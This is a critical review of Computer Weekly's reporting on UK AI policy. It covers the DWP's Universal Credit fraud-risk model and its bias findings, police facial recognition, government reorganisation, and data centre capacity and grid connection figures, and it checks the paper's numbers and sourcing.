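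The third report, Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*, adds the most because it draws on Narayan's speech at the AI Summit in London as well as on the release, *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge*. It includes his complaint that the public hears "a story of AI inevitability", and his answer that Britain should decide for itself how to use the technology. The backing for the aim in the headline was £500,000 worth of computing time, which came to 160,000 hours on the specialised chips that run AI models, or about £3 an hour. According to the release, this time was reserved for the best projects from one weekend's hackathon. The reporter quoted no developer on whether the offer would persuade anyone to build in Britain.

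### The benefits fraud model

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. Fraudsters exploited these advances, and in 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine learning model to score requests for fraud risk. The riskiest requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

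The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal "fairness analysis" of the system. The Guardian was the first to report on it, in December 2024. Computer Weekly's follow-up, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, credited the Guardian's report as the source of its quotations from the charity and the department. Computing also published a follow-up, *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system*.

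In the 11-page analysis, dated February 2024, officials compared how often the system referred people from different groups and what came of those referrals. They found "statistically significant" differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether the system wrongly picked out disabled people more often than others. Officials did not test for race, sex, religion or sexual orientation.

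The Department for Work and Pensions said the differences raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, because a human always makes the decision. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

DWP's whole defence was that its staff would catch the computer's mistakes. Computer Weekly then asked whether the department had assessed automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output, which the analysis did not mention. DWP did not reply before publication.

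The report never mentions advances. It describes a system that vets "thousands" of benefit payments, although the number of requests was far higher. The headline also presents a difference between groups as proof of bias. An accurate model will flag one group more often if fraudulent requests are more common in that group, so finding bias also requires knowing how often the flags are right.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published the following July, supplies some of that information. The department compared each age group with people aged 35 to 44. The model flagged both younger and older people more often than this group, but its flags were more often correct for those under 35 and less often correct for older people. DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it, but kept it in use.

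The model flagged foreign nationals more often than Britons. Staff then refused the same proportion of flagged requests in both groups, which meets one common standard of fairness. But a larger share of all foreign applicants than of British ones had a request flagged that staff then approved. DWP concluded that flags on foreign nationals were less likely to be correct, which contradicts its own results.

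DWP also partly answered the question about automation bias. Staff don't see the risk score or which cases the model referred, and they also receive some cases from a control group. DWP put the median delay at one day for legitimate requests that the model had flagged.

That same month Computer Weekly covered the subject again, using documents obtained by the privacy group Big Brother Watch. It quoted the group's claim, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, that the model "displays consistent, statistically significant bias". The group estimated that the model scored almost a million requests a year. The group also treated nationality as a proxy for ethnicity, which DWP says the data cannot support.

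*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), a later article in Civil Service World, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5m in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused. DWP credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. When Civil Service World asked whether the savings had covered the cost of the model, the department did not say.

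### Police and civil servants

Computer Weekly has done more original reporting on facial recognition. Its *Top 10 police technology stories of 2025* includes one on Essex Police's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist. The force had to assess whether this might discriminate. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the assessment under freedom of information law and gave it exclusively to Computer Weekly. Essex had relied on tests of different algorithms, which other forces used and developers had trained on different populations, so the tests could not show whether its own software was fair. Big Brother Watch provided some of the criticism, but the paper also consulted other experts, one of whom called the assessment "clearly inadequate".

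Computer Weekly also investigated Microsoft. Documents from the Scottish Police Authority showed that the company would not tell the authority where police data in its cloud services would be processed. A month later, Computer Weekly published an analysis by Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant who had searched obscure pages of Microsoft's documentation. He found that Microsoft's staff or contractors could access such data from 105 countries. The story is more about cloud computing than AI, but it is good evidence that the paper will investigate a very large supplier.

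Most of the other stories on the list report on work by other people or organisations. Amnesty International wrote a 120-page report on software that predicts crime, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission argued that the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition was unlawful. Two legal academics, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, found that police trials had produced little clear evidence of benefits.

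Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, supplied figures showing that the Metropolitan Police scanned nearly two million faces in 2024 and made 804 arrests, a rate of 0.04%. That rate is a poor measure of accuracy, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on a watchlist. The number of people officers wrongly stopped would be a better measure. Compliance was still an open question in August 2026, when Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the data protection regulator's audits of police forces had mixed results.

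Computer Weekly added less in its coverage of office tools for civil servants. In June 2025 it reported on a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, listing the departments that took part and quoting a prepared statement from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, that AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day". Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* gave the main result in its headline, and added that 82% of participants wanted to keep using AI tools while 17% reported no time saved. All these figures depend on users' own impressions, which are weak evidence that a department gets more done.

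### What the paper argues in its own name

Glick criticised the DSIT break-up in a Computer Weekly leader, *Digital downgrade*, writing, "Frankly, it's a mess." He did not consider the department a success either. He wrote that it had never been coherent, that Kendall had never wanted to run it, and that at one point five of the eight managers with digital responsibilities were interim appointments.

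His main reason for keeping it was that its existence showed the government was serious about technology, which is a weak reason to keep an organisation that he himself said worked badly. He is more persuasive about GDS, which has to push other departments into changes they have resisted for years and would now have to do that from inside DCMS.

Computer Weekly had suggested in a news analysis that AI might be better placed than before, but Glick called the new arrangements for AI "a bit of a sop". He credited AISI with a solid reputation, but doubted that anything Britain did in AI would matter much compared with US and Chinese spending. He wanted Britain to lead in putting AI to use, and wanted ministers to spend more time with corporate chief information officers and less with the companies selling AI. He was therefore asking for more influence for the paper's readers, who are those information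 officers, and less for the suppliers who pay for most of the paper. The leader does not discuss AI regulation or the dangers of AI.

In a guest article for Computer Weekly, *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, a member of the House of Lords hoped for a law regulating AI across the whole economy. The peer also shared Glick's worry about GDS and welcomed Vallance's appointment. The article quotes Laura Gilbert, a former director of the government's AI incubator, who said that staff had finally received new laptops after the last reorganisation in the same week that Burnham began another.

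The Post Office scandal gives the paper an obvious argument about AI, that officials should not believe a computer over a person without checking. A limited search found no leader in which Glick makes this argument, though he may have made it elsewhere. The paper's news reports come closer. In February 2026, Flinders covered a Lords debate on how courts treat computer evidence and described the minister's promise as ambiguous. The paper applied the same lesson directly to AI when it asked DWP about automation bias.

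Computer Weekly also publishes an annual list of the most influential people in British technology. *UKtech50 2026* (2026) ranked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, first for helping to establish Britain's reputation in AI. In earlier years the paper combined a judging panel's choices with a readers' vote, but its summary of the 2026 issue does not explain the method. The list ranks influence, so first place is not an endorsement, but the paper honoured the head of a Google company in the same month that Glick wrote of DSIT's reputation for being too close to big American technology firms.

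## How has it covered data centres and their demand for electricity?

Some of Computer Weekly's most original work on AI policy is about data centres. Its reporters used planning applications and energy certificates to estimate how much capacity Britain has and how much it may get, and they explained their methods. They also made careless errors, and a later recount contradicted one of their headlines. Other articles, on grid connections and AI Growth Zones, rely almost entirely on officials.

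### Why data centres became an AI policy question

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity for computers and cooling. The industry measures a site's capacity by the most power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000MW). Britain has about 2GW, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, 2026). The government thinks the country will need 6GW for AI by 2030.

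Data centre developers can wait up to eight years to connect to the electricity grid, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. They also need planning consent, which councils sometimes refuse, and some sites need a lot of water for cooling. The BBC's *Data centres to be expanded across UK as concerns mount* reported that Anglian Water had objected to a 435-acre site in North Lincolnshire, although the developer said its planned closed-loop cooling system would not strain the supply.

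The government has designated five AI Growth Zones to get around these delays. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out what a developer gets:

- **Grid connection:** Projects in a zone get priority when another project leaves the queue, and the government can have capacity reserved for them at a particular connection point. It is also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines.
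- **Cheaper electricity:** From April 2027, large data centres would get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the grid can carry away, so using the power nearby saves money. Officials say other customers will not pay for the discount.
- **Planning:** A national team of specialists advises councils, and in England ministers can take over an application.

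English councils also keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which DSIT valued at roughly £5m to £10m a year for each completed site.

Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI growth zones strategy* covers the planning help and the need for at least 500MW of power, but not the discount. Its timeline runs to January 2026, two months after DSIT published the discount's terms, yet the text still says councils will hear about their bids "sometime in the summer of 2025". Nearly all of its material comes from ministers and official documents, with a few claims from councils that wanted a zone. It includes no comment from operators, residents or independent analysts.

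### Counting planned data centres

In September 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Britain had 173 data centre projects under way or planned, with a capacity of more than 14GW. The figures came from Barbour ABI, which collects planning applications and sells the information to the construction industry. ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026), a Russian summary of the story, gives the main results. London and the M4 corridor had 82 of the projects, but the bigger ones tended to be further north. In six months Scotland had gone from four projects to 14, and from 0.9GW to 2.4GW.

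A project here can be anything from a single building to a large campus. The story called the 14GW "committed", which ServerNews defines in one place as approved but unfinished projects and in another as any unfinished project in the planning system. The second definition is much looser because it includes applications that a council may yet refuse. Both exclude a further 4GW that developers had announced without applying for permission. Barbour ABI itself uses another definition, projects that started in the past two years or should start in the next five, and counts 247 of them.

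Planned capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build. A project with planning consent still needs a grid connection, finance and usually a tenant, and the largest sites open in stages. The 1GW Elsham Tech Park in North Lincolnshire would not be complete until 2037. Another 1GW scheme, at the former Cottam power station in Nottinghamshire, would run on small nuclear reactors, which also need to be built.

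*Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026), published by the news site The Lead, found nearly 20GW of planned or announced projects. Companies already active in the data centre business accounted for only 5.3GW. Much of the rest came from property and infrastructure companies, some still hoping to find a buyer or a tenant.

The growth since March is also uncertain. ServerNews gives a starting point of 114 projects and 10GW, and notes that the counting method had changed. But in March Computer Weekly's *Hit the north! UK datacentre focus shifts to M62 and points north* had reported 119 projects and 8GW. Planned capacity therefore rose by about 40% from the revised figure, or by 75% from the figure published in March.

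The recount undermined the March headline more seriously. That article called the M62 corridor the most active region, with 44 projects against 40 for London and the M4. The M62 runs between Liverpool and Hull, but the paper had included sites at Caernarfon and on Anglesey, in north-west Wales. In the September figures, the March totals are 18 for the M62 and 52 for London and the M4. The finding that many of the largest projects are in the north and Scotland still holds.

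Computer Weekly acknowledged that its capacity figures were rough. Only 28 of the 119 applications gave a capacity in megawatts, while 90 gave a floor area. The reporters used the 22 that gave both to work out how the two were related, then estimated the capacity of projects that gave only a floor area. They warned that the results were probably too low, because newer chips draw more power in the same space. That leaves 23 applications that gave neither figure, and the article does not explain how the reporters handled them. It also repeatedly gives regional totals as "3.3MW" or "2.3MW" when the figures should be in gigawatts, a thousandfold error. It quotes only Barbour ABI's chief analyst, Steve Shelley, who knows the data well but works for the company that sells it.

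### From gigawatts to electricity use

Capacity is the most power a site can draw at one moment. Its electricity use over a year also depends on how hard it runs. Suppose that developers built all 14GW and that the sites ran at an average of 75% of capacity. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

14GW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 ≈ 92,000 gigawatt-hours, or 92 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Great Britain uses about 300TWh of electricity a year, according to official statistics cited in Boswall's *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*. The new data centres would therefore use the equivalent of about 31% of that.

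The assumed 75% load is reasonable. Boswall gives a range of 70% to 75% for most existing sites. DSIT claimed that a 500MW data centre could save up to £80m a year, which at £24 a megawatt-hour implies a load of about 76%.

The Commons Library's figures imply a much lower load. Clark says data centres consume around 2.5% of the UK's electricity, or about 7.5TWh if total demand is 300TWh. Running the existing 2GW at full capacity for a year would take 17.5TWh, so sites would be averaging only 43% of capacity. At that rate, the planned 14GW would add about 53TWh, or 18% of current demand. However, the 2.5% figure dates from a Lords debate in January 2025, and Boswall's estimate of current use is twice as high.

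A low load would fit Alexander's finding that much of today's capacity is unused. The property firm Savills (2026) reports a vacancy rate of 8% in early 2026, down from 27% ten years earlier, which seems to contradict her. But the vacancy rate counts only unrented space. A company can rent a hall for future growth and leave much of it idle, so the two findings could both be right. If so, Britain could get more computing from its existing sites, although many of them would not suit the newest AI equipment.

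Alexander measures capacity by IT load, the power that the computers need, and explains that cooling and lighting need extra power. Neither of Computer Weekly's two analyses from the first half of 2026 makes clear whether its megawatts include cooling. New sites that just meet the government's preferred efficiency standard would draw 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. At that ratio, if the 14GW is IT load, the 92TWh in the example becomes about 120TWh.

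### Will Britain have 6GW by 2030?

Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, from spring 2026, is the most ambitious of these articles. To find existing data centres, the reporters searched the public registers of energy performance certificates for buildings that used unusually large amounts of energy for their size. They checked the results against floor area, heating fuel and words in the descriptions. They found just under 190 likely sites, with a combined capacity of 1.59GW. They then added projects that had planning consent and should open by 2030, which brought the total to 4.9GW.

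| Source | Existing capacity | Future capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly, spring 2026 | 1.59GW at just under 190 sites | 8.1GW planned |
| ServerNews, on the September story | 2.6GW at 82 sites | More than 14GW planned, plus 4GW with no application |
| Alexander, October 2026 | 2.1GW at 154 sites | Nearly 20GW planned or announced |
| Clark, November 2026 | About 2GW | 6GW needed by 2030 |

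Computer Weekly's first estimate of existing capacity is about a fifth below the Commons Library's. With the Library's figure, the total for 2030 would be 5.3GW, still short of 6GW. With the 2.6GW that Computer Weekly reported in September, the total would be about 5.9GW, leaving almost no shortfall.

The article's conclusion still holds because the government's 6GW figure refers only to capacity that can run AI. Computer Weekly estimated that 77% of existing sites were smaller than 10MW, and explained that AI equipment needs liquid cooling and far more power per rack of computers. Its description of the 6GW was more exact than the Commons Library's summary, which gives the figure as data centre capacity in general.

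The article is less accurate elsewhere. It calls the 6GW a target, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had presented it as a forecast of what the country would need. It describes 6.2GW as the total for "unapproved projects" due by 2030, but its argument holds only if that figure includes approved ones. It also gives the number of proposed data centres as 190, which is the number of existing ones.

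The reporters examined whether Britain would reach 6GW but not whether it needed to. Alexander did argue that the government had based the policy on industry claims that "don't stand up to scrutiny". Computer Weekly quoted only Kyle.

### The grid queue

Early in 2026 the government announced plans to move important projects, including AI data centres, up the queue for grid connections. Computer Weekly's *UK government reforms could see datacentres jump grid connection queue* uses only official sources: the energy minister, Michael Shanks; a director of the energy regulator, Ofgem; and public documents. Computer Weekly did not speak to anyone whose project might have to wait longer as a result of the plans.

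The documents did add useful detail. About 140 data centres had asked for 50GW, more than the country's peak demand of 45GW on 11 February. Only 71 of them, with about 20GW, had made a financial commitment, and Ofgem expected many projects in the queue to fail. But the article opens with the government's claim that the queue had grown by 460% in six months, then gives Ofgem's figures of 41GW in November 2024 and 125GW in June 2025, a rise of about 205%. These growth figures may measure different things, since the government's refers only to the transmission network, but the article does not discuss the difference.

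In July Ofgem proposed a commitment fee to discourage speculative projects. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the queue for grid connections then held 315 data centre projects. By 7 December it held 373, with requests totalling 75.8GW, according to *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026). Only 8.2GW of that was due to connect by 2030. Campbell works for Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes much of the data centre construction, but the figures are Ofgem's.

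### Planning disputes and the Data Centre Covenant

Foxglove was also a main source for Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*. Buckinghamshire Council had twice refused a large data centre on a former landfill site in the green belt at Iver. The Labour government overruled the council in July 2025. Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan went to court because ministers had not required an environmental impact assessment.

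Three days before the first hearing, in January 2026, the government conceded in a letter that the permission should not stand. Officials had decided that the project did not need an assessment because the developer, Greystoke, had promised measures to limit its effects. But the permission did not bind Greystoke to all of those measures. The government called this a "serious logical error" in the letter, which Computer Weekly saw and quoted at length.

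The article's only outside comment came from the two groups that brought the case. Greystoke and the council did not reply, and the article quotes no residents. The headline makes the concession sound like a judgement on the government's whole approach to technology companies. The law firm Gowling WLG gave a narrower and more convincing reading, calling the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn".

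Later policy supports the law firm's view. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, sets five tests for developers: help to lower electricity bills, invest in the local area, meet high environmental standards, create jobs and strengthen national security. The covenant is voluntary, but "strategic" data centres that pass the tests get help connecting to the grid faster. According to Clark, "exceptionally strategic" ones may run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. A draft policy published alongside the covenant would let ministers decide on projects above 100MW, starting from a presumption in favour of consent. A limited search found no Computer Weekly report on the covenant, though there may well be one.

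### Technical detail and sympathy for the industry

Computer Weekly writes for specialists, which probably helped it to publish its methods in detail and to explain why an old data centre cannot simply switch to AI. It still made basic errors with units, and Alexander, writing for general readers, defined capacity more clearly.

None of the five Computer Weekly articles examined here quotes a data centre operator, and the Iver story was openly hostile to a developer's case. The paper's opinion pages, however, are closer to the interests of the suppliers who provide most of its income. *The power crunch*, for example, presents electricity as a "hard limit" on AI and describes a turn to on-site energy and liquid cooling, which suppliers sell.

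Where the news coverage leans towards the industry, it assumes that Britain should build more. The growth zones guide treats planning objections mainly as a cause of delay. *Data dive* warns that the country will miss 6GW "unless operators get a move on", and finds it "perhaps worrying for Scotland" that most of the capacity planned there still lacked consent. Many people in Scotland worried instead that too much would be built. CMS's *Scotland’s AI data centre ambitions face potential pause* (2026) reported that by August the Scottish National Party had passed a motion that could lead to a freeze on new projects, on the grounds that those already proposed would need more than one and a half times Scotland's peak electricity demand.
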